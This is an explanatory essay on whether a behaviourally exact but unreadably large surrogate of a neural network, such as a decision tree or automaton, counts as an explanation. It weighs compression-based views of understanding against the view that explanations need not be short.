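# Whether a faithful but unreadably large surrogate model still explains a neural network

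## How an accurate copy of a neural network becomes too large to read

A surrogate model approximates a trained neural network in a symbolic form that people can in principle read, such as a decision tree, a list of rules, a finite automaton or a program. Researchers build surrogates because a network does not come with an explanation of how it works. More accurate surrogates tend to be larger. One small enough to read usually fails to match some of the network's outputs, while one that matches them all may have thousands or millions of parts. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether a surrogate that large explains anything.

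### Known weights, unknown workings

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by coefficients called weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(-3) = 0. One layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. An automatic procedure called gradient descent sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples.

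Anyone with a trained network's file has every number in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is a strange position for a science. Researchers can run the network on any input, reproduce the result perfectly and change any internal value precisely, yet they still do not understand the system. Networks, in the paper's phrase, are grown and not built. No engineer drew up a plan that researchers could consult, and a single weight means very little apart from the others it works with.

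One can even write down every multiplication and addition that leads from a given input to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. But they think it is typically a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) likewise grants that listing all of a network's operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation, and says the hard part is making an explanation both complete and intelligible.

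### Surrogates, approximate and exact

The easy way to get a surrogate is to train one. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, sampled many inputs, recorded a model's output on each, and fitted a decision tree to the results. A decision tree is a flowchart of tests in which each path ends at a leaf that holds an answer. For classification, they scored the tree by how well its answers matched the model's on inputs held back for testing.

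One test used a controller that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. A seven-node decision tree approximated it with a single rule, which was to push the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least -0.286 and its angle is at least -0.071. Anyone can apply that rule, but the tree earned an estimated reward of only 152.3 when it ran the cart itself, compared with 200 for the original controller. A tree limited to 31 nodes earned 190, but still matched the controller's choice in only 86.8 percent of test cases.

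An exact surrogate gives the same output as the network on every input in a stated domain. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) produce one by transforming the network itself into an equivalent tree, without fitting it to samples. They note that decision trees are easier to interpret "if small enough", and that exact ones become harder to follow as they branch and deepen. The tests in these trees are also harder to read, since each typically compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, while an ordinary tree checks one input at a time. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be too complex to understand, and they use it mainly to calculate something simpler, which is how much each input contributed to the output.

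A description is readable if it is small enough, and its pieces are plain enough, for a person to follow it and use it to predict the network's behavior. The seven-node cart rule easily meets both conditions. A tree with only a dozen leaves might not, if every test adds up forty measurements, each with a different coefficient. Theorists often measure size by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) splits description length into a structural part and a part that depends on the reader.

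### The same outputs by different steps

A surrogate is behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and mechanistically faithful if the steps it describes match the steps of the network's computation. It can be behaviourally faithful without being mechanistically faithful. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can put the same list into the same order by quite different procedures. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, cite the same problem as a common motive for looking inside networks, because success at a task does not reveal which of many possible algorithms produced it.

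Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a version of the stricter standard that is measurable in principle. An explanation meets it to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own, so producing the right final answer through different intermediate values is not enough.

Olah's toy model shows that a replacement can reproduce a network's outputs without using the network's method. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Olah trained a transcoder on it, which is a replacement for one layer that must predict the layer's output from its input while keeping few of its own internal features active at once. On ordinary data, the transcoder recovered the network's real method. When Olah repeated one data point so that it made up about 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that switched on for that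 point and reproduced it whole. The network has no such feature and processes each number separately. Olah presents the result as preliminary, and the system is very small. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in another toy model with a known mechanism. There, a replacement that spans several layers can turn a chain of dependent steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts while still matching the model's behaviour.

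An exact restatement therefore has perfect behavioural faithfulness by definition, over its domain, and whatever mechanistic faithfulness it happens to have.

### A two-unit network restated exactly

The absolute-value network for a single number is small enough to work through by hand. It has two units and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). For x = 3 the units give 3 and 0, for x = -3 they give 0 and 3, and the sum is 3 either way. The program "if x is positive return x, otherwise return -x" is an exact restatement because it agrees with the network on every real number.

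The general method behind this little translation relies on activation patterns. An activation pattern is the record of which units are on (giving a positive output) and which are off for a given input. Two units allow four conceivable patterns:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(-x) | Inputs with this pattern | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | every x above 0 | x |
| off | on | every x below 0 | -x |
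| on | on | none: x would have to be both above and below 0 | |
| off | off | x = 0 only | 0 |

Except at x = 0, only two of the four on/off patterns occur, and they correspond to the program's two branches. A ReLU that is on passes its input through unchanged, and one that is off outputs zero, so fixing the pattern removes the nonlinearity. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, define an activation region as the set of inputs that share a pattern. Within each region, the whole network computes one linear function, however deep it is.

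The network can therefore be rewritten as a tree that tests whether the first unit is on, then the next, and so on through the layers. Each path ends in the linear formula that holds there. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) build such a tree in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* and delete any path whose conditions contradict one another, as "on, on" does above. Their small example, a network for the exclusive-or of two binary inputs, has four paths, one of which is impossible.

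Even here, the program's mechanism doesn't fully match the network's. The program checks a sign and follows one branch, while the network always computes both units and adds them. Someone could reasonably call the program a faithful summary of the mechanism, since its branches correspond to the network's regions, or object that it contains a decision where the network has a sum.

Each unit is either on or off, so h units have 2^h possible patterns. How many can occur depends on the number of inputs. With one input, each unit switches at no more than one point on a line, and *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) shows that a single layer can then have at most h + 1 patterns. For two units, the limit is three. ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 - x) reaches it because both units are on between -1 and 1. The absolute-value network has only two patterns because its units switch at the same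 point. With two inputs, each unit switches along a line, and two crossing lines cut the plane into four regions, as *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates, so all four patterns can occur.

One layer with h units and n inputs can produce at most C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + ... + C(h, n) patterns, where the terms are binomial coefficients. This sum equals 2^h when n is at least h. A layer of twenty units can produce up to 21 patterns with one input, 211 with two, and 1,048,576 with twenty or more, so a tree with one leaf per pattern could have over a million leaves.

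These are upper limits, and Hanin and Rolnick found that typical networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum for deep ones. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted regions in flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for three layers of twenty, and changed little during training. This result is less reassuring about a whole tree than about a slice, because their theorem improves on 2^h only when the units outnumber the inputs, and a digit image has 784 pixels.

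### Repairing a surrogate one disagreement at a time

A surrogate can become huge by converting every pattern at once, or gradually through counterexample refinement. Refinement starts with a small surrogate and repairs it whenever a search finds an input on which it disagrees with the network. For the absolute-value network, the first surrogate might be "return x". At x = -2, this surrogate returns -2 and the network returns 2. Adding a branch that returns -x for negative numbers removes every disagreement, so the loop stops at two branches. For a network made of fifty different linear pieces, the loop would keep adding branches until every piece had its own.

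In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) run a loop of this sort on recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal list of numbers at each step. Their surrogate is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that also reads a string symbol by symbol, then accepts or rejects it. A learning algorithm runs the network on chosen strings and builds a candidate automaton that matches the network's classifications.

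Finding a mistake in the proposed automaton is the difficult step, because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's internal states into a few coarse groups, which gives them a second, rougher automaton, and they explore the two automata side by side. When the two disagree on a string, they run it through the network. If the proposed automaton is wrong, they return the string to the learning algorithm as a counterexample, and the algorithm produces a new automaton. If the grouping is wrong, they split one group in two and resume the search.

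Repairs add parts because a single part cannot give two different answers. Suppose the network accepts strings whose brackets balance, and the proposed automaton is in the same state after reading "(" as after reading "((". It must then treat both strings the same way whatever follows. But when a closing bracket is added to each, the network accepts "()" and rejects "(()", so the repaired automaton needs two states where it had one. In the bracket experiment that Weiss and colleagues ran, each counterexample led to an automaton that handled one more level of nesting. A decision tree grows for the same reason. If two inputs arrive at one leaf and need different formulas, the leaf has to become a test with two leaves below it. In a list of rules, the repair is usually an added exception.

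Some repairs, such as shifting a threshold, do not make the surrogate larger. But no step of the loop gives up a correct answer to save space, so the surrogate keeps growing as long as the search finds disagreements. Weiss and colleagues mention automata with more than 30,000 states. A search that finds no disagreements does not prove that none remain. Weiss and colleagues note that deciding whether an automaton is equivalent to the network is probably intractable, and that agreement between their two automata does not guarantee equivalence. The absolute-value program counts as an exact restatement because a short argument covers every x, and the loop alone cannot supply such an argument.

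### What the question asks

The question of whether a huge, accurate surrogate explains the network combines several questions. Beisbart (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, observes that what interpretability is and how to achieve it depend on what explanation and understanding are, which are old problems in the philosophy of science.

Whether the surrogate explains the network depends on how the two are related, and can be decided without considering whether a person can read the surrogate. The answer depends on what an explanation has to contain, including whether it is enough for the surrogate to produce the same outputs as the network or whether it must also follow the same steps.

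Whether the surrogate gives someone understanding depends partly on that person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the view that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. On this view, an explanation can be accurate even if nobody has grasped it.

The weights are already exact, so an exact surrogate is progress only if its form makes something easier, such as calculating the contribution scores that Monke and colleagues get from their trees. The gain also depends on the job. Williams and colleagues argue that the most useful level of description depends on whether researchers want to control a network's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. A million-leaf tree could help with one of these jobs without making the network any easier for readers to understand.

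One of the two main answers in the literature links explanation to compression. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes good explanations as ones that "compress observations by exploiting regularities in data". On this view, a surrogate as large as the network it copies explains little or nothing, however accurate it is.

The other answer is that an explanation need not be easy to follow. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) defends a version of this answer, arguing that neural networks are explainable and that what makes them interpretable is a separate question. On this view, a correct account of a network is still an explanation even if it is too long for anyone to read through.

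## The view that an explanation must be shorter than what it explains

A sequence of ten thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1 can be described much more briefly as "ten thousand digits, alternating between 0 and 1, starting with 0". Anyone who has this description can work out the 7,000th digit. Ten thousand coin flips almost certainly have no such short description, and the only way to pass them on is to list them. In *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, Peter Grünwald builds a theory of learning on this contrast. Any regularity in data can be used to shorten its description, so a learner who finds a shorter description has learned something about the data.

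The same idea gives a test for explanations of neural networks. A network that works on new inputs must have learned some regularities. An explanation should state those regularities, which will make it shorter than what it explains.

### Explanations plus corrections

Length alone is a poor test, because a one-line explanation can be wrong about most inputs. The usual remedy is a two-part code. Write f for the function the network computes and E for an explanation of it. Describing f by way of E costs

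L(E) + L(f | E)

bits. L(E) is the description length of the explanation, and L(f | E) is the number of further bits that someone who already has E needs to recover f exactly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the principle to Jorma Rissanen, who introduced it in 1978 for choosing between statistical models. The rule is to prefer whichever model has the smallest sum. (A proposal called surprise accounting adds up a similar pair of terms.)

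Suppose a network answers yes or no to each of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, and a surrogate disagrees with the network on 1,000 of them. Naming one input takes 20 bits, so a list of the exceptions takes about 20,000 bits. Counterexample refinement shortens this list by making the surrogate longer. A new 200-bit branch that fixes 500 disagreements shortens the total description, because it replaces about 10,000 bits of exceptions. A branch that fixes one input by testing all 20 of its bits does not shorten the total. A refinement loop that never compares these lengths can end up memorising the network one input at a time.

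An exact restatement needs no corrections, so its total length is L(E). Whether that counts as short depends on what it is compared with. A network that takes images of 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values, has about 10^1888 possible inputs. Compared with a table of all its answers, almost anything is a compression, including the file of weights. Requiring compression is therefore a meaningful restriction only if the explanation must also be shorter than the weights. With 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, the network takes 3.2 million bits. A tree with a million tests, each with 784 coefficients at the same precision, takes nearly 8,000 times as many.

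### Parity of 20 bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For strings of 20 bits, a table with one answer per string takes 1,048,576 bits. A decision tree that tests one bit at a time has 1,048,576 leaves, because changing any single bit changes the parity and so every path must test all 20. A program can instead add up the bits and return the remainder after division by 2. In Python this is `sum(x)%2`, which takes eight characters, or 64 bits, not counting Python itself.

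All three descriptions are exact, but the program also works unchanged on strings of 21 bits, while the table and the tree would have to double in size. No smaller tree is even roughly right. A tree that tests only 19 bits on each path is correct on exactly half of the inputs, which is no better than guessing, and the corrections would again take about a million bits.

Now suppose that coin flips fill in the table instead. Most such tables have no short program, because there are far too few short programs. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a bound that implies fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Yet the random table's tree is smaller than parity's, typically with about 750,000 leaves or fewer, because neighbouring leaves that happen to hold the same answer can merge. Judged by their trees, random noise would be slightly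 simpler than parity. Both trees are exact and far too large to read. This is perhaps the best single argument for the compression view, because only the search for a shorter description reveals that parity follows a rule a child could learn and the random table follows none.

### Understanding as compression

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) turns the idea into a general account of understanding. On this account, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. The person stores a compact kernel and knows how to derive the rest from it. Wilkenfeld measures compactness with the two-part code.

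The leading example is a logic student who memorised an entire proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, they would have lost the rest. A seasoned logician has never memorised the proof but can rebuild it from the rules of the system and a general grasp of how such proofs work. On exam day the student may recite more true statements about logic than the logician could, so the difference between them can't be the number of truths each has stored.

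Wilkenfeld also argues that a person's understanding of a very complicated thing must be simpler than the thing itself, because a mental state too complex to fit in the person's mind can't be the understanding we credit them with. The argument applies directly to oversized surrogates, because someone who studies a million-leaf tree can take away only a simplification of it, and any understanding they gain lies in that simplification. Running the tree on a computer doesn't change this. Wilkenfeld holds that a person who merely knows which button starts a program that makes extensive predictions does not understand much.

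Wilkenfeld's account of understanding is comparative, so it is weaker than the claim that explanations must compress. His young daughter, told that a meeting ran long, has some understanding of why he is late, although she has compressed nothing. Wilkenfeld replies that his spouse, who can infer much more from the same fact, understands his lateness better. By the same reasoning, a long and accurate account of a network could give some understanding, though less than a short one would.

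Short descriptions also help predict new cases. A curve with enough coefficients can pass close to all 22 noisy measurements and then fail badly on the next one, while a simple quadratic misses most points slightly and predicts well. Wilkenfeld concedes that if someone cared only about those 22 points, the complicated curve would give more understanding than the quadratic plus a list of its errors. Which description gives more understanding therefore depends on the range of cases one wants to cover. A surrogate that gives the most economical account of a network on a fixed test set may not do so on later inputs.

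Trained networks provide some evidence that brevity and generalisation are linked. In grokking, a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly begins to handle new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network's internal complexity, measured by description length or a similar quantity, typically falls when this happens. This is a reason to expect networks that generalise to have shorter descriptions than networks that memorise, although people may not be able to find those descriptions.

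Accuracy has to remain a separate requirement. *Compressing Graphs*, which builds on Wilkenfeld's account, notes that adding falsehoods can make a body of information more compressible. The two-part code accounts for this in its second term, because every falsehood in E adds to the corrections.

A larger gap remains between understanding and explanation. Wilkenfeld's theory shares its central insight with unificationist accounts of explanation, but it is about what goes on in a person's head. He mentions the hope of grounding explanation in understanding, and someone who shares that hope can conclude that an object nobody can compress explains little. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher keep the two apart, and a reader who agrees with them can accept all of Wilkenfeld's examples and still call the million-leaf tree an explanation.

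### Sparse autoencoders as codes

Interpretability researchers have applied the same arithmetic to sparse autoencoders, one of their standard tools. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a larger network's activations, the numbers its units produce on a given input, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. Training usually rewards sparsity, meaning few active features at once, because a short list looks easier to interpret.

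Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and a receiver who has the dictionary rebuilds the activations. If L0 features out of D are active, and each strength takes B bits, the message costs at most about

L0 × (B + log2 D)

bits, because picking one entry out of D takes log2 D bits. One published autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 has 65 active features per token (a word or piece of a word), a dictionary of 25,000 and strengths of 7 bits. That comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly, at the same precision, takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the autoencoder a little, since it recovers only 93 percent of the variance.

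It also leaves out the dictionary, which the sender has to transmit once. At 8 bits per number, 25,000 entries of 768 numbers each take about 154 million bits. Saving 3,971 bits per token makes up for that after about 39,000 tokens, which is very little text for a language model.

The formula shows what goes wrong when sparsity is the only goal. To get the same accuracy from fewer active features, each feature has to be more specific, so the dictionary has to grow. At the extreme, the dictionary has one entry for every possible input, only one feature is active at a time, and the autoencoder is a lookup table. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so for sequences of 128 tokens the dictionary would need 50,257^128 entries, a 602-digit number. Identifying the active entry takes 1,999 bits and recording its strength takes 7 more, for a total of 2,006, compared with 1,405 for the ordinary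 autoencoder. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, which multiplies the two terms where their formula adds them.) The corrected total is still fewer bits than sending the raw activations would take, so message length alone does not rule the scheme out. But the dictionary also has to be sent, and it is so large that the savings on any amount of text could not make up for it.

A huge decision tree resembles this dictionary. Each input ends at exactly one leaf, so the tree is as sparse as possible, and any single path may be easy to follow. But for a tree that computes parity, identifying the leaf takes 20 bits, as many as identifying the input.

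Counting bits also helps decide how finely to divide features. Suppose features A and B are each active half the time, independently. With one dictionary entry for each, an average of one entry is active. Replacing them with three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together, lowers the average to 0.75, so a reward for sparsity favours the split. But the description grows from 2 bits to about 2.4 when each entry has its own code. If A and B always occurred together, a single joint entry would shorten the description from 2 bits to 1. Sparsity favours a joint entry in both cases, while description length favours it only in the second.

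Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits by training autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error. The narrow ones learned dots and small fragments, and the widest learned features that looked like whole digits from the training set. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This is encouraging, but the test used one small dataset, and the researchers themselves judged the strokes to be the most meaningful features.

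Besides compression, they require that a person be able to understand each feature separately, because 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to study. Their code describes the network's activations, which are different from its computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly treats a short description of the parameters as only a proxy for a short description of what the network computes with them.

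### Wiring, parts and meaning

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues extend the two-part code to whole networks. They point out that researchers, unlike a statistician with noisy data, know exactly what they are trying to describe. Researchers can therefore set a limit on error and look for the simplest explanation within it, instead of trading brevity against accuracy.

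One way to measure an explanation's length is to represent the network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the wiring and the contents of the boxes. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to connect those contents to terms a person understands, and this number varies from person to person. The sum of the two complexities is an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation.

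Their worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. They allow 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire. Drawn as a single box with 256 parameters, the classifier takes 2,096 bits to describe. A second diagram sends part of the input through a shared bottleneck that feeds both the animal scores and the colour scores, and takes 1,824 bits. In a third, the colour scores no longer depend on the bottleneck, and the total falls to 1,744. The third diagram is the shortest, and it also lets a reader think about animals and colours separately.

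Compression doesn't always make an explanation easier to understand, because a rewriting can save bits by using boxes that are harder to interpret. Under the parsimony criterion, a shorter diagram gives an explanation at least as concise overall only if representation complexity falls by at least as much as interpretation complexity rises. The last step in the classifier example saved 80 bits. If the new boxes had taken 100 more bits to interpret, the rewriting would have made the explanation less concise overall.

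Connections also add to an explanation's complexity. Splitting a box into several makes each one simpler but adds connections between them. Gauderis and colleagues warn that an exponentially large diagram undermines behavioural faithfulness, because the interpreter can't feasibly combine all the interactions. An exact tree gives the network's outputs however large it is, so the warning seems wrong if taken literally. It makes more sense as a claim that the reader can no longer work out the whole from the parts. In the parity tree, for example, every leaf is trivial to interpret, but a reader can't see the rule by looking at a million of them.

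Gauderis and colleagues have a reason to expect that smaller diagrams exist. They cite a result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into pieces with only a few inputs each. Parity of 20 bits, for instance, is a chain of 19 exclusive-ors with two inputs each. The number of pieces grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which can still mean millions for a large network. The result also doesn't provide a way to find the pieces or guarantee that they mean anything to a person. To argue that people could understand them, Gauderis and colleagues appeal to a conjecture that most of the important behaviour of a capable system is understandable to humans. Much of the hope that compression will lead to understanding depends on this conjecture, although their theorems do not.

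### Short descriptions in made-up languages

An obvious objection is that anyone can make a description short by inventing a language for it. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to alter an ordinary programming language so that a very short program produces any chosen long string. Similarly, someone could define a language in which the letter N stands for the whole of GPT-2. "N" would then be an exact, one-character description of GPT-2 that explains nothing about it.

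The standard reply is the invariance theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, written C_U(x) for programs in a language U. If U and V are both general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant b such that

|C_U(x) - C_V(x)| ≤ b for every string x.

Putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest program for x in V gives a program for x in U, and the interpreter is the same length whatever x is. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of LISP and Python, whose shortest programs for any string differ in length by at most a constant. If a language uses the letter N to stand for GPT-2, its interpreter has to contain GPT-2. The constant is then about as large as the model, so counting the interpreter cancels the saving from writing the model as N.

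However, *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) adds that the choice of machine strongly affects the result for short sequences. Kolmogorov was more optimistic. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote his expectation that reasonable languages would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", a difference that hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*. By that standard, we can safely call a thousand-bit program simpler than a network of several million bits, but a different coding scheme could change the 80-bit saving in the animal classifier.

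Decision trees raise a more serious difficulty because the theorem applies only to general-purpose languages, and a tree can't loop or keep a running total. For parity, the gap in size between the tree and the program roughly doubles with each extra bit, so no constant bounds it. A large tree alone is therefore not evidence that the function lacks a short explanation.

A mechanical conversion from network to tree is itself a program, so anyone who has the weights and the converter can produce the tree. The tree's Kolmogorov complexity therefore exceeds the network's by at most the length of the converter, however long the printed tree is. Since the tree doesn't contain much more information than the network, critics of exact surrogates have to object to its length when written out in the form a reader would use.

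### The shortest description is uncomputable

No program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity. Bédard proves this by supposing that such a program exists and deriving a contradiction. A second program could use it to check all strings in order until it finds one with a complexity above 2,000 bits, and then output that string. If the complexity calculator and the search instructions take 1,000 bits, and specifying the number 2,000 takes about 20 more, the second program is about 1,020 bits long. Yet it outputs a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can output. If the calculator is longer, a higher threshold gives the same contradiction, because the number of bits needed to write the threshold grows only with its logarithm. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), Paul Vitányi explains why one can't simply run every shorter program to see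 which of them produce the string. Some never stop, and no general method can identify those in advance.

We can compare two explanations without knowing the shortest one possible, so this does not rule out judging explanations by length. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* notes that any description someone writes down puts an upper limit on the complexity, even though there is no general way to certify that it is the shortest. The 64-bit parity program is shorter than the million-bit table whether or not a 60-bit program exists. The bit counts for autoencoders and the animal classifier can be compared in the same way.

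The reply leaves critics of large surrogates in a weaker position than defenders of short ones. Someone can show that a network has a short explanation by producing it, but in general nobody can prove that it has none. Bédard bases this on a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's: for any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a level of complexity that the system can't prove any particular string exceeds, although all but finitely many strings do exceed it. A million-leaf surrogate with no known shorter alternative may be the best available description of its network, or a short description may exist, as it does for the parity tree, without anyone having found it. The question is easier within a restricted language. Exhaustive search can, at least in principle, find the smallest decision tree over 20 bits, and for parity the argument about flipping bits already shows how large that tree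 must be.

### Short descriptions that explain little

A zip archive of a network's weights restores the network exactly and may be much smaller than the original file, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that humans could not understand even these smaller networks in any meaningful way.

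Defenders of the compression view can answer this with Wilkenfeld's requirement that people be able to use the compression to reconstruct what they need. He discusses a system of logic whose only connective is the Sheffer stroke, meaning "not both". It is more economical than a system with "and", "or" and "not", but most people could only learn its proofs by rote, so he denies that it gives more understanding. In the terms that Gauderis and colleagues use, zipping a file reduces representation complexity but increases interpretation complexity, because a reader has to unzip it before interpreting anything. The weakness of this answer is that it depends entirely on interpretation complexity, which nobody has a good way to measure.

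Training scripts are a harder case. Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, though the trained network has millions of weights. They think meaningful understanding requires compactness, at least so far, and conclude that people currently understand such networks best through the recipe that produces them: the architecture, the learning rule and the measure of error that training reduces. The recipe is useful because someone who has it can change it and train something new, whereas someone with only the weights can do little beyond the original task.

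With the same data, random seed and arithmetic, a training script can reproduce a network's weights exactly, so it seems to be a perfectly faithful description. It is a short one only for someone who already has the training images, because a fair count of its length has to include the data. Lillicrap and Kording stress that most of the information in a working model comes from the world, and that much of it is arbitrary. For example, no general principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them.

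That reply fails when a short program can generate the training data. One line of code can generate every example needed to train a network on parity. A network that learns Go only by playing against itself needs the rules, a random seed and a great deal of computing time. In such cases the training script is a short and exact description of a large network, but reading it doesn't show why the network ranks one move above another. Counting computing time as part of the description's length hardly helps. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, but a training run of 10^20 steps would add only about 66 bits.

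Prequential coding, an established way of measuring description length, leaves out the model. The sender and receiver run the same learning algorithm, and the sender transmits only what the receiver needs to correct each successive prediction. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends this method for neural networks because it does not require working out how long a description of the model would be. The method can compress the data very well without anyone writing down what the network learned.

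So the compression view is plausible only if brevity is one requirement among several. Gauderis and colleagues also require that an explanation contain enough to reconstruct each component it covers, not only the final output. Strictly speaking, a training script passes this test, since running it recovers every weight, but none of its steps corresponds to a step in the trained network's computation. The researchers suggest that future work should measure complexity for observers with limited computing power, which would model human readers better and might exclude scripts that take weeks to run. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already raised the question of what it would mean to understand a network whose wiring, learning rule and training data researchers know in full.

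Lillicrap and Kording accept that some networks have no compact description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play in tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but any small set of rules for Go leaves out much that would improve a player's game. They expect systems with broad, human-like abilities to be even harder to compress. On the compression view, whatever is incompressible in such a network has no explanation beyond a list of what the network learned. That seems right for a table of coin flips but is harder to accept for a network, because the list would contain facts about balloons and thousands of other things, and someone who could look them up might predict the network's answers very well.

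## The view that complexity does not stop an explanation from explaining

Erasmus and colleagues would not reject such a list for being long. They take four definitions of explanation that philosophers of science had already worked out for purposes other than explaining neural networks, and find that none limits an explanation's size.

### Four accounts of explanation

On the deductive-nomological account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, an explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one law of nature, or law-like statement, among its premises. For example, magnets attract ferrous metals, and someone has put a magnet near a steel bearing, so the bearing moves. Suppose a physicist replaces the law about magnets with ten more detailed laws that together entail it, and adds measurements of friction and distance. The argument is now harder to understand, but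 it is still an explanation on this account because its conclusion still follows from laws and facts.

Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers events that laws make only probable. A mutated BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, which helps explain why a patient with the mutation has the disease. Further statistical facts may raise or lower that probability, so they can weaken the explanation, but they don't change the kind of inference it uses.

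Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account requires an explanation to cite some of the causal processes and interactions that lead to the phenomenon. For example, noise-cancelling works because two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, meet and interfere. On the new mechanist account, an explanation describes, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon, as a textbook diagram of protein synthesis does. Erasmus and colleagues write that "Complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less," so on their view either kind of explanation still explains after we find more processes or smaller parts, though it becomes harder to follow.

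Their general claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that a phenomenon remains just as explainable however complex its explanation becomes. They grant that complexity can make an explanation worse, but the thesis is about whether something is an explanation at all. They even count explanations that include irrelevant facts. Someone who explains why salt dissolved and adds that a magician had hexed it has still given an explanation, though a bad one.

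Their main example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. To explain one classification deductively, they would list the network's architecture, all its weights and the numbers that encode the image, then add the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. To explain it mechanistically, they would describe the nodes and layers and the signals that pass between them. They think the classification has an explanation even though nobody could hold either of these in mind.

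On this view, an explanation remains an explanation as it grows, but a large, exact surrogate may not have been one to begin with. A leaf of a decision tree usually expresses a generalisation, namely that any input meeting certain conditions gets a certain output, and this can serve as the law-like premise of a deduction. (Erasmus and colleagues use "law-like" loosely enough to cover the effects of one network's weights.) But in the tree for the parity of 20 bits, each leaf covers a single input, so its "law" merely repeats the fact that needed explaining. The same is true of the four-leaf tree for two bits, so size is not the problem. On the mechanistic accounts, a tree of any size also fails to explain the network if it matches the outputs by different steps, because it describes a mechanism that the network does not have.

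### Turning one explanation into another

According to Erasmus and colleagues, most philosophers of understanding hold that understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it and meeting a further condition that depends partly on the person. They disagree about what that condition is. Strevens, for example, describes it as a psychological state of grasping, and de Regt as an ability to see roughly what a theory implies without calculating. An engineer may therefore understand a network from an explanation that means nothing to a radiologist.

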